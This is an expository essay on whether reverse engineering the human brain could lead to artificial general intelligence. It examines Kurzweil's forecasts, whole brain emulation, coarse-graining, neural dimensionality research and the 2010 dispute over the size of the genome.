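# Reverse engineering the human brain as a route to artificial general intelligence: the arguments and their weak points

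## What reverse engineering a brain means, and the argument for it

Reverse engineering the human brain means learning its principles of operation well enough to implement them in another medium, usually a computer. Some forecasters regard it as the surest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has made the best-known case for it in a series of books since 1999. He holds that the brain's design is compact, that models of it get simpler at higher levels of description, and that most human thought is pattern recognition. If he is right, neuroscientists with good enough instruments will work out the design and engineers will then build it. Critics dispute nearly every step, and laboratories built the strongest AI systems of 2026 without a blueprint of the brain.

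### Three projects

People who talk about building a brain in a computer may mean any of three things, which require very different amounts of neuroscience.

Whole brain emulation copies one particular brain. Technicians would scan its structure in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave as the original did. The usual starting point is Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They separate emulation from simulation. Treat a brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f, given inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a further rule g:

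x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also f, give or take a relabelling of the states. (No model can meet the strict version for a chaotic system, and three neurons are enough for chaos. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.)

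*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it had none.

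According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulating a brain requires little understanding of it. The builders need a database of the shapes of the neurons and the places, sizes and types of the synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. They also need the local rules by which these parts change from moment to moment. They don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how the parts together produce intelligence. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

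Deciding which details go into the database still takes some understanding, though. Zanichelli and colleagues list several whose importance they think experiments will have to settle: glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), hormones, signalling peptides, direct electrical contacts between neurons and the rules by which synapses change with activity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's authors, gives a shorter list of what an emulation needs: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. The essay also predicts that understanding will come after emulation, from experiments on the copy.

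Extracting principles is reverse engineering in the strict sense, and it is what Kurzweil has in mind. It would produce an account of how the brain does what it does, general enough that an engineer could apply it without using neurons. This project requires by far the most understanding, because the engineer must know which features are essential to how the brain works and which are accidents of biology. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, complains of "an embarrassment of riches", because neurons can perform so many operations that it is hard to discover which ones they do perform. He names three guides: the task that the observed behaviour demands, the data (usually incomplete), and the physical limits on what cells can do, above all energy supply. Success would give engineers a design for making minds to their own specification, rather than a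 copy of any particular person.

In the least demanding project, an engineer borrows an idea from neuroscience, tries it in a machine, and keeps it if the machine works better. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey of brain-inspired AI, recommend borrowing synaptic plasticity, sparse communication by spikes (brief electrical pulses) and association across the senses. They also cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that the visual system processes images in a hierarchy, which later inspired convolutional networks, a family of image-recognition programs. This kind of borrowing requires very little understanding, and an idea can be good engineering even if it is poor neuroscience, so its success in a machine is weak evidence that anybody understands the brain. Anyone who counts today's neural networks as a success for reverse engineering has to show that their designers did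 more than borrow ideas in this way.

### The brain in numbers

The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*, the introduction to a *Scientific American* special edition of September 2026. She compares it with the fruit fly's brain, whose 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections an international consortium has fully mapped. By those figures, a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons and two million times as many connections.

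Both human figures are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a 2009 study of four men's brains. The four counts average 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap satisfactorily. It hardly matters for forecasting AGI, since no argument on either side would change if the count were off by a factor of one and a half.

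The synapse total is also an estimate, which researchers get by multiplying the estimated number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome* then halves the product to avoid counting each synapse from both ends. A total of 100 trillion means a little under 1,200 synapses per neuron. The Asimov Press essay implies that the true average is roughly 3,000 to 6,000, which would put the total between 130 and 520 trillion, depending on the average used and whether the product is halved. "On the order of 100 trillion" is about as precise a claim as anyone should make. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the density of synapses in mouse cortex at close to one per cubic micrometre, which largely explains why mapping them is slow.

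*How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. General intelligence therefore does not need much power, though the machines people know how to build may not be able to match the brain's efficiency.

Most discussion of reverse engineering concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which is central to perception, language and planning. It makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the number of neurons in the cortex at 16 billion, or 19% of the brain's total, and also reports counts from individual brains ranging from 7 billion to 32 billion. Most of the brain's other neurons are in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head that coordinates and times movement and also plays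 some part in cognition. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one across mammals.

The elephant departs from that ratio. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, with 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that this concentration is linked to the animal's sensory and motor specialisations. The rest of the brain has about 6 billion neurons, well under half the number in the human cortex alone. A raw neuron count is therefore a poor guide to general intelligence, and a theory of the brain has to cover where the neurons are and what they do there.

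### Marr's three levels

Having a complete description of a brain is different from understanding it. The most widely used account of what understanding requires comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr proposed four nearly independent levels at which one has to understand a nervous system. He later reduced them to three and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

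The top level of description covers what the machine computes and why it computes that rather than something else. A cash register adds because addition is the only way of combining two numbers that meets people's expectations of a bill: an empty basket costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same separately as together, and a refund cancels a purchase. This level leaves out the digits and cogs the register uses to add.

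The middle level concerns the representation and the algorithm. One can write thirty-seven as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII in Roman numerals. With decimal digits, the machine can add the right-hand column first and carry any tens to the next column. Roman numerals would need a different and much clumsier procedure, though the sum would be the same.

At the bottom is the hardware. Toothed wheels can carry out the column-by-column procedure, and so can transistors, or a child with a pencil.

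Marr's levels constrain one another only loosely, which gives reverse engineering its appeal. Somebody who knows what the brain computes, and by what algorithm, can build a system that does the same in whatever material is cheapest. Emulation copies the mechanism instead. An exact copy of the cash register will add even if the person who made it doesn't understand addition. The hard case lies between the two, and involves working out what the wheels are for from a perfect drawing of them. Marr was pessimistic about this because he thought people grasp an algorithm more easily by studying the problem it solves than by studying the mechanism that runs it.

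"Level of description" can also mean, more loosely, how finely someone models a system, whether as molecules, neurons, circuits or whole regions. A model of circuits is coarser than a model of molecules, but it may still describe hardware in Marr's sense. An algorithm instead describes the procedure the hardware carries out. Kurzweil's claim that models of the brain get simpler at higher levels could mean that coarser models of the hardware are simpler, or that algorithms are simpler than the circuits that run them. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

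### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the case for reverse engineering as a road to AGI runs as follows.

1. The brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible. (The objection here is about reach: a thing can exist in living tissue and still be beyond what people can work out, or afford to compute.)
2. The brain's design is compact. (Critics object that the genome, the usual measure of compactness, does not contain the whole design.)
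3. Models of the brain get simpler at higher levels. (Critics answer that in biology closer study tends to turn up more complication, with no simple layer waiting above it.)
4. The tools for observing the brain improve fast enough. (Few people deny the improvement. They deny that more data bring understanding in proportion.)
5. The brain's main operation is pattern recognition, which machines can do. (The usual reply is that reasoning, and the building of new thoughts from known parts, are something else.)
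6. So understanding the brain will yield AGI on a forecastable date. (Even someone who grants the rest can doubt the date, or expect AGI to arrive first by another road.)

Premise 1 is the least disputed, but it proves less than it seems to. Sandberg and Bostrom base it on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute anything that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is a computation of that kind, some program can reproduce it. They add that this does not show that running the program is feasible. It also does not show how to find the program, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before people worked out how to do it.

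The other premises do not matter equally to all three projects. Emulation needs premise 1 and a very demanding version of premise 4, but not premises 2, 3 or 5. With good enough scanners and computers, one could copy a brain even if it had a sprawling design, no simple higher level and a dozen unrelated modes of thought. Borrowing hints from the brain requires almost none of the premises. Only extracting principles depends on all of them, so an objection that is serious for Kurzweil may not affect the case for emulation.

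If the tools for studying the brain improve exponentially, even a large error in estimating the work shifts the predicted finish date by relatively few years. Suppose the work is fixed and the rate at which the tools get through it doubles every d years. Underestimating the work by a factor of k then makes the predicted date only about d × log₂(k) years too early. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data bandwidth of neural recordings (neurons recorded at once, multiplied by sampling rate) has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, which means it has doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, a thousandfold underestimate of the work would make the date about 25 years too early. If the rate doubled every year, the error would be about ten years.

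This is why believers in exponential progress worry so little about how complicated the brain turns out to be, and they are right if their assumptions hold. But the calculation treats recorded data as progress towards understanding. It also assumes that the doubling will continue. According to the same report, no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and physical constraints are likely to keep such recordings out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future.

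## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's claim that models get simpler at higher levels

Around the turn of the century, Kurzweil added a schedule to the general case for reverse engineering. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a computer of that power to cost $1,000 by about 2023. To be intelligent, he thought, the computer would also need what he called the software of intelligence, and the most promising way to get that was to copy the brain's design. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he expected the software around 2030.

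That date depended on progress in brain scanning. Econlib (2005) quotes an interview in which Kurzweil said that the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year. He said researchers already had mathematical models of "a couple dozen regions", and he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid 2020s. The 2001 essay went further, forecasting complete maps of every relevant feature of every neuron and synapse by the third decade of the century. Robots the size of blood cells would do the scanning from inside the capillaries.

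In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil grants that no single breakthrough will bring total understanding of the brain. He thought of it as hundreds of regions, each with its own methods, which researchers would work through one at a time as the data came in. Within a region the wiring repeats, so an engineer who wanted only the principles could ignore most individual connections. A couple of dozen regions out of several hundred is perhaps a tenth of the job, but with instruments that double in power every year, that looks close to completion.

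### The two showcase models

Kurzweil's argument relied mainly on two models. The engineer Lloyd Watts wrote one of them, a model of the early stages of human hearing. The cochlea, in the inner ear, continuously separates sound by frequency and sends the result to the brainstem along some 30,000 fibres. There the signal splits into five parallel pathways. Some cells measure the energy in each frequency band, others detect sudden onsets, and the medial superior olive compares the arrival times at the two ears to locate the sound. Watts programmed the transformation that each stage performs instead of copying the neurons one by one, and the resulting model could locate and identify sounds in real time. According to Kurzweil, simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computation that the biological neurons could in theory perform.

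Kurzweil (2006) reports that psychoacoustic tests, which measure what listeners can hear and tell apart, gave "very similar results" for the simulation and for people, but he gives no figures. He also says the model covers 15 regions of the auditory cortex, which seems to be a mistake. The chart of the model in his 2001 essay consists almost entirely of structures below the cortex, with the auditory cortex as a single item at the end. Watts's own account in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (2012) fits the chart better. He writes that by 2003 neuroscientists had a good understanding of the cochlea and the auditory brainstem, and he credits later studies with identifying the cortical regions used to separate mixed sounds and understand speech. By 2008 the work had led to noise-reduction products for mobile phones, so it was an engineering success, though in the part of the hearing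 system furthest from thought.

The other showcase was a simulation of the cerebellum. *Timing Mechanisms in the Cerebellum* (Medina, Garcia and colleagues, 2000) used it to study how animals learn to time a response. The simulation had 12,000 granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up the cerebellum's input layer and about half of all the neurons in the human brain. The test was eyelid conditioning, in which an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, until it learns to close the eye just before the puff is due. This task suits a simulation well because neuroscientists know which fibres carry the tone and which carry the puff, and can feed artificial signals into the matching inputs of the simulation.

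Kurzweil (2007) said that this simulation could easily be scaled up, and that the cerebellum "has been reverse engineered". He was right about the scaling. Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012), in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*, increased the number of granule cells nearly ninetyfold, to 1,048,576, and on graphics processors the larger version took only about twice as long to run. It learned well when the puff followed the start of the tone by 250 or 750 milliseconds, and it was more reliable than the small version at 1,000 milliseconds. Like rabbits, it learned nothing at 100 milliseconds. But both versions failed completely at 1,150 milliseconds, an interval that rabbits can learn.

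Li and colleagues then connected the same circuit to a simulated cart and had it balance a pole. They didn't retune the circuit's internal parameters, but they had to redesign the error signal. When the signal came only after the pole had tipped too far to save, the simulation learned to balance it by the third trial, then lost the skill, relearned it and lost it again. Making the signal proportional to the tilt fixed this. A circuit built to explain blinking could therefore also balance a pole, which is good evidence that the cerebellum repeats one general-purpose computation, as Kurzweil believed.

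His claim that the reverse engineering was finished was premature. Fifteen years later, in 2022, *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons* added a newly mapped connection to the established simulation. This connection lets Purkinje cells inhibit some of the small neurons that inhibit them. Purkinje cells are the large neurons that provide the output of the cerebellar cortex. Without the connection, the activity of those small neurons in the simulation did not correlate with the learned blinks.

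The cerebellum simulation works neuron by neuron, so its success shows that a modeller can simplify neurons a good deal, whereas Watts's model is a better example of a region that can be described more simply than its cells. Both models cover unusually well-understood parts of the brain, and the cerebellum is also unusually uniform, so their success is weak evidence about the neocortex, which Kurzweil regarded as the least understood part.

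### How the dates turned out

The mid 2020s passed without effective models of the whole brain. Scanning from outside the skull improved much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he put the resolution of functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in living brains, at one to three millimetres, and he expected the resolution of such scanners per unit of volume to double every year. Twenty doublings from one millimetre would have reached a hundredth of a millimetre by 2025, about the size of a neuron's cell body. Feinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging at 7 Tesla*, reached roughly 0.4 millimetres, about four doublings in 18 years. Electrical and optical recording from inside the brain improved faster, but Zanichelli and colleagues' figures imply a doubling only every two and a half years. Nobody has scanned a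 brain with robots in its capillaries, and the complete map of a human brain that Kurzweil forecast for the 2020s is still far off.

Kurzweil's separate forecast, that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, may still prove right. He held to it in Marketplace's *Ray Kurzweil on the surprising simplicity of the human brain* (2013) and kept the date in *The Singularity is Nearer*. But in 2013 his evidence of being on track was Watson, an IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM's engineers had not built Watson from models of brain regions. If human-level AI arrives by 2029 without such models, Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly but been wrong about how it would be built.

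### Three meanings of "simpler"

Kurzweil's schedule rested on the idea that "Models often get simpler, not more complex, as we go up", and a late finish does not refute that idea. One of his examples is the pancreas, where a model of how the whole organ regulates insulin is easier to write than a full model of a single insulin-producing cell.

Kurzweil's claim is about models, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about brains. *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a brain cannot be simpler than the cells it contains. The best model that substitutes for a brain, however, can be simpler. Likewise, in the pancreas example, the model of the organ is short because it covers one question, about insulin, while the model of the cell has to cover hundreds. A fair comparison would pick one question and then check which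 level of description answers it with the simpler model.

"Simpler" can mean at least three things. A model may have fewer variables, it may have a shorter description length (the size of the shortest program that generates the behaviour), or it may take people less effort to find.

The number of variables in a system, the length of its shortest exact description and the effort needed to work out that description can vary independently. A grid of a billion squares, each of which turns black or white at every step according to the colours of its neighbours, has a billion variables but can be described in a few lines. A century of daily temperatures for one town has a single variable, but its shortest exact description is long because much of the record follows no rule that anyone could write down. A good cipher consists of a short program and a short key, but nobody can recover the key from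 the output in any reasonable time.

Kurzweil's forecasts for AGI depend on the higher-level model being easy to find. A short model would not help them much if it took two centuries to find. Nearly all his examples, though, are about how many variables a model has or how long it is. He even gives a reason to expect the search to take a lot of work, saying that one has to understand one level of science before going up to the next, as with physics and then chemistry. If that were true of the brain, a simple higher-level theory would save no work at the lower levels.

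The history of science supports Kurzweil's claim better than his own rule does. Robert Boyle published the relation between the pressure and volume of a gas in the 1660s. Daniel Bernoulli did not derive it from the motion of particles until 1738, and most physicists did not accept that kind of explanation until the middle of the nineteenth century. But Boyle could measure pressure and volume directly, and he knew they were the quantities he wanted. Nobody knows which few quantities, if any, would describe a piece of cortex in the same way.

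### A gas and a computer

Gases show the claim at its best. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full account of their motion would need at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. For most purposes an engineer needs only pressure p, volume V and temperature T, which obey

pV = NkT

where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. The reduction works because pressure is an average over an enormous number of nearly independent collisions, and the fluctuations of such an average shrink in proportion to 1/√N. It also works because the molecules are interchangeable. Swap any two and the gas behaves as before.

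Neurons are less obliging. Suppose N neurons each fluctuate with variance σ², and any two have an average correlation c. The variance of their mean activity is

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)c]

If c is zero, the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as N grows, as in the gas, but if c is positive, it levels off at cσ². If c were 0.1, the average of even a billion neurons would fluctuate about a third as much as a single neuron. Neurons that share inputs have correlated activity, so adding more of them does not make the details cancel. They are also not interchangeable, because swapping the connections of two cortical neurons may alter something the animal has learned.

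Kurzweil's favourite comparison is with a computer. Describing the physics of one transistor takes difficult equations, but a programmer can describe a whole processor in a handful of pages by its instruction set, the list of basic operations it can carry out. This is true, but the description is short partly because it leaves out the software. Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), a post by the biologist PZ Myers, points out that programming a perfect emulator of an Intel chip does not also produce the video game *Halo: Reach*. Explaining what a particular computer is doing also requires describing the program it is running, which may be far longer than the instruction set.

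Kurzweil has a reasonable answer. The brain acquires most of its software by learning, and Kurzweil estimates that interaction with the world increases its complexity by a factor of more than ten million. Someone building an AGI would not have to copy any of that. The builder would need the starting structure and the learning rule, and could let the machine learn the rest. This moves the claim, however. What has to be simple is now the initial design and the way it learns, and the brevity of an instruction set is no evidence about either. (The size of the genome may be, and Kurzweil's critics attacked him on that point in 2010.)

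Computers also have cleanly separated levels because engineers designed them that way. A digital circuit restores every voltage to a clean 0 or 1 at each step, so small irregularities in the transistors never affect the program. Brains evolved under no pressure to be easy to describe, and they could come to rely on any irregularity that happened to help.

### When coarse-graining works

Coarse-graining, the replacement of many detailed variables with a few summary ones, succeeds under conditions that physicists and systems theorists understand fairly well. One is a separation of time scales. Let x stand for the slow variables of a system and y for the fast ones:

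dx/dt = f(x, y),  ε dy/dt = g(x, y)

When ε is very small, y settles almost at once to a value that makes g zero. If that value is stable, one can write y as a function of x, y = h(x), and eliminate it. This leaves dx/dt = f(x, h(x)), which contains only the slow variables. The method looks promising for brains, whose processes range from ion channels opening in under a millisecond to memories lasting decades, but fast events in the brain can have lasting effects. At many synapses, the order of two spikes within a few tens of milliseconds determines whether the connection strengthens or weakens, and the change can last. A model that averages over those milliseconds therefore loses the information that controls learning.

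Another condition is weak coupling between the parts. The best-known account of it is in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. He imagined a well-insulated building divided into rooms by thick walls, with each room divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start uneven, the cubicles within each room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from one another for hours. After a short time, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through their aggregate state. For a linear system dx/dt = Mx, this means that M is a block-diagonal matrix plus a small term that links the blocks.

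*The heuristic of decomposition and localization* describes a common research strategy in which scientists break a system's task into subtasks and look for the component that performs each one. The paper calls near-decomposability the strategy's crucial assumption, meaning that interactions between components matter less than interactions within them. If they matter as much, a component studied alone may behave quite differently than it does in place.

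A system can also simplify because most of its parameters hardly matter. James Sethna, Mark Transtrum and colleagues call models of this kind sloppy. Suppose C(θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the data. Near the best fit, the matrix of second derivatives

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²C / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

gives the cost of changing the parameters. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the fit gets worse along one of them. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally sloppy parameter sensitivities in systems biology models*, computed these for 17 published models of biological processes. The eigenvalues typically spanned a factor of more than a million. Because the cost grows with the square of the change, a modeller could alter the loosest combination a thousand times as much as the stiffest for the same loss of fit. Sethna's group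 regards this as a reason why simple theories work at all, since only the few stiff combinations need to survive into the higher-level description. But the stiffness depends on what C measures. A parameter that hardly affects a neuron's average firing rate may still decide what the neuron learns.

Biologists use coarse-graining successfully. In the review *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, the physicist De Domenico (2025) argues that the collective dynamics of a living system often predict its future better than information about its individual parts. This is close to Kurzweil's position. But De Domenico also holds that we cannot fully understand the logic of a living system without specifying the network that carries it out, which gives less support to the idea of extracting the brain's algorithm and discarding the wiring.

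### Schierwagen's objection

The Brains Blog's *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023) observes that most neuroscience takes near-decomposability for granted. Researchers who study patients with damage to one region, or who look for the region that becomes active during a task, assume that regions interact weakly enough for these methods to be informative. Andreas Schierwagen, a computer scientist at the University of Leipzig, thinks the assumption is false for cognition.

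Schierwagen (2011), in *Reverse Engineering for Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, bases his argument on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's account of modelling. Rosen distinguished the causal links between states of a natural system from the logical links between statements in a formal model. A scientist encodes measurements of the system into the model, works out what they imply, and decodes the results into predictions. The model is good if the predictions match what the system does. A model can pass this test even if its parts don't correspond to parts of the system, and Rosen held that in truly complex systems they generally will not. Schierwagen concludes that cognitive scientists must abandon the assumption that complex cognitive systems can be decomposed, and with it the standard method of reverse engineering. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*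 (Schierwagen, 2012) makes the same criticism of research programmes meant to derive new kinds of computing from brains.

The objection identifies a real assumption but does not show that it is false. Systems can be decomposable to different degrees, and Simon's condition allows for some interaction between the parts. We have to measure how strongly brain regions interact, because we cannot infer it from a general argument about modelling. The auditory brainstem was decomposable enough for Watts to build something useful from models of its parts. Schierwagen would need evidence that the regions behind reasoning and planning are less decomposable.

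*Getting over Atomism* disputes the argument that the brain's functions can't be decomposed because a brain area does different things in different contexts. The paper uses multiplexing, in which one neural signal serves more than one function through modulation, to show that researchers can still say what a part does if they specify the context. This seems right, and it answers the objection to decomposition. It gives less support to the claim that models get simpler at higher levels, because listing the contexts for every part makes a description longer.

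Another complaint is that the phrase "reverse engineering the brain" can make it sound as though a tested procedure already exists and only lacks enough data. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij point out in *Modern Alchemy* that reverse engineering is not a single method even in engineering.

### Single neurons and small circuits

How much detail a brain model can leave out is partly an empirical question. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) took a detailed biophysical simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, fed random input patterns to its synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the simulation well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptor, whose response depends on the local voltage, a network with a single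 hidden layer was enough. People often cite this result as proof that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network, and that brain models will therefore need far more detail than engineers suppose.

Caution is warranted because the target was itself a simulation, and the number of layers depended on the kind of network the researchers used. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the original networks had needed millions. They did this by building in slowly fading memory and two stages of nonlinear summation, features a neuroscientist would expect. The neuron had a much shorter description than the first attempt suggested, and finding that description took some knowledge of biology.

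A complicated neuron is consistent with Kurzweil's claim, since he said that neurons were more complicated than regions. But the claim requires that the complications stop mattering when many neurons work together. The best evidence that this can happen comes from Eve Marder's laboratory, which studies a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit, with different strengths for the synapses and different properties for the cells. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a realistic rhythm, and the parameters of some of these had almost nothing in common. The laboratory later found that real animals vary as well, with two- to fourfold differences between individuals in the ion channels of the same identified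 neuron.

This is what a sloppy system should look like, and it means that a modeller who cares only about the rhythm can ignore many details. But averaging the parameters of working models can produce a model that behaves differently. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) collected simulated neurons that each fired one spike per burst, then built a neuron from their average parameters. It fired three spikes per burst. The parameter combinations that produced one spike lay in a curved region, and their average fell outside it.

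The insensitivity also doesn't hold everywhere. When Marder's group warmed the circuits of different crabs, all of them kept a normal rhythm up to about 23 °C, but above that they broke down in different ways. What happens under unusual conditions depends on the details that a simple model omits under ordinary ones.

### How many dimensions a brain uses

Recording many neurons at once allows a more direct test. The activity of N recorded neurons at any moment is a point in a space with N dimensions. If the points stay close to a flat surface with only ten dimensions, ten numbers can summarise the population's activity almost as well as N.

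In simple tasks, models often do get simpler at higher levels. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had monkeys move a cursor on a screen with the activity of about 90 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters) in the motor cortex. Ten dimensions captured most of the units' shared activity. The researchers then changed the rule that converted activity into movement. The monkeys largely regained control within hours when the new rule could use patterns within the ten dimensions, but mostly failed when it needed patterns outside them. This is better evidence than a statistical summary, because the dimensions predicted what the animals could learn. But Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019), in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, found that monkeys could produce patterns outside the original dimensions after several days of training,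 so the dimensions are not a fixed limit.

The tasks may also explain the result. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simple task limits how many dimensions anyone can observe in neural activity. If an animal keeps repeating the same few smooth movements, its neural activity traces a few smooth curves, which cannot fill many dimensions however complicated the brain is.

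Larger recordings with richer stimuli give a different result. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while showing them 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice to separate the repeatable response from noise, and ranked the dimensions by how much of that response each explained. The nth dimension's share was roughly proportional to 1/n. On such a curve, dimensions 11 to 100 together explain about as much as dimensions 101 to 1,000, so there is no natural cutoff. Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the curve were much flatter, tiny changes in an image would cause large changes in the response. The mouse's neural code seems to have about as many dimensions as it can without becoming this sensitive.

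In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling of dimensionality with neuron number* (2024), Manley, Lu and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. They split the neurons into two groups and counted the dimensions in which activity in one group reliably predicted activity in the other, which excludes noise confined to single cells. The count kept rising as they included more neurons, without levelling off. Sixteen dimensions, linked to the animal's behaviour, contained half of the variance. The many others had no obvious relation to anything the mouse was seeing or doing.

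Both camps can quote this paper, and part of their disagreement is over how to count. A common measure of dimension is the participation ratio, which gives more weight to the large dimensions. For N neurons of equal variance, whose squared correlations average q, it equals

D = N / (1 + (N − 1)q)

As N grows, D approaches a limit of 1/q. If q were 0.01, D would never exceed 100, even if every neuron in the brain were recorded. The number of small but reliable dimensions, however, could keep rising without limit. A few dozen variables are probably enough to predict how a mouse will move. Understanding how it thinks also requires finding out whether the small dimensions contribute to its thinking, which nobody has shown either way.

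High-dimensional activity can still have a short description. A single exponent describes most of the curve that Stringer and colleagues found. Zezhen Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, found a similar regularity in larval zebrafish, where variance is spread across dimensions in much the same way in a random sample of neurons as in the whole brain. But these laws describe the statistics of the activity, and an engineer could know them perfectly without knowing what the brain computes.

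In *Coarse Graining, Fixed Points, and Scaling in a Large Population of Neurons* (2019), Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues applied the physicist's procedure to recordings of more than 1,000 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. They merged the most strongly correlated pairs of neurons, then paired the merged variables in the same way, and so on. In a gas, the merged variables would soon follow the bell curve that results from adding up independent quantities. In the hippocampus, their distribution settled towards a different stable shape, and several of their properties changed with group size according to simple power laws. So coarse-graining did reveal order, though of a different kind from the order in a gas. It is less clear what this order reveals about the circuit, because in *Latent Dynamical Variables Produce Signatures of Spatiotemporal Criticality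 in Large Biological Systems* (2021), Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman reproduced the same power laws with simulated neurons that had no connections to each other and only responded to a few shared, slowly changing signals.

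## The 2010 dispute over the genome: is the brain's design short?

Kurzweil wanted engineers to copy the brain's starting structure and its way of learning, and let the machine learn the rest. This saves work only if the starting structure is simple, and his main evidence for that was the size of the human genome. Because DNA guides the brain's growth from a single cell, Kurzweil concluded that the brain's innate design cannot contain more information than the DNA, which would fit in a smaller file than most films.

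### The size of the genome

Each DNA base is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million and then reduces it by an amount that has changed over the years. In his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, he removed redundancy, such as a sequence called ALU that recurs hundreds of thousands of times, and put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. That figure implies that the genome compresses by a factor of 35. By 2006 he was giving a range of 30 to 100 million bytes (a factor of 8 to 27), and in 2010 he settled on 50 million (a factor of 16).

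In 2010 he called the compression lossless, meaning the whole genome could be recovered from the smaller file. No known method comes close to the compression he claimed. Programs designed for DNA compress the human genome to roughly 1.6 bits per base, or about 620 million bytes. Repeated sequences save less space than one might expect, because the copies have mutated separately and a lossless file has to record the differences. Even deleting every copy of ALU would shorten the genome by only about a tenth.

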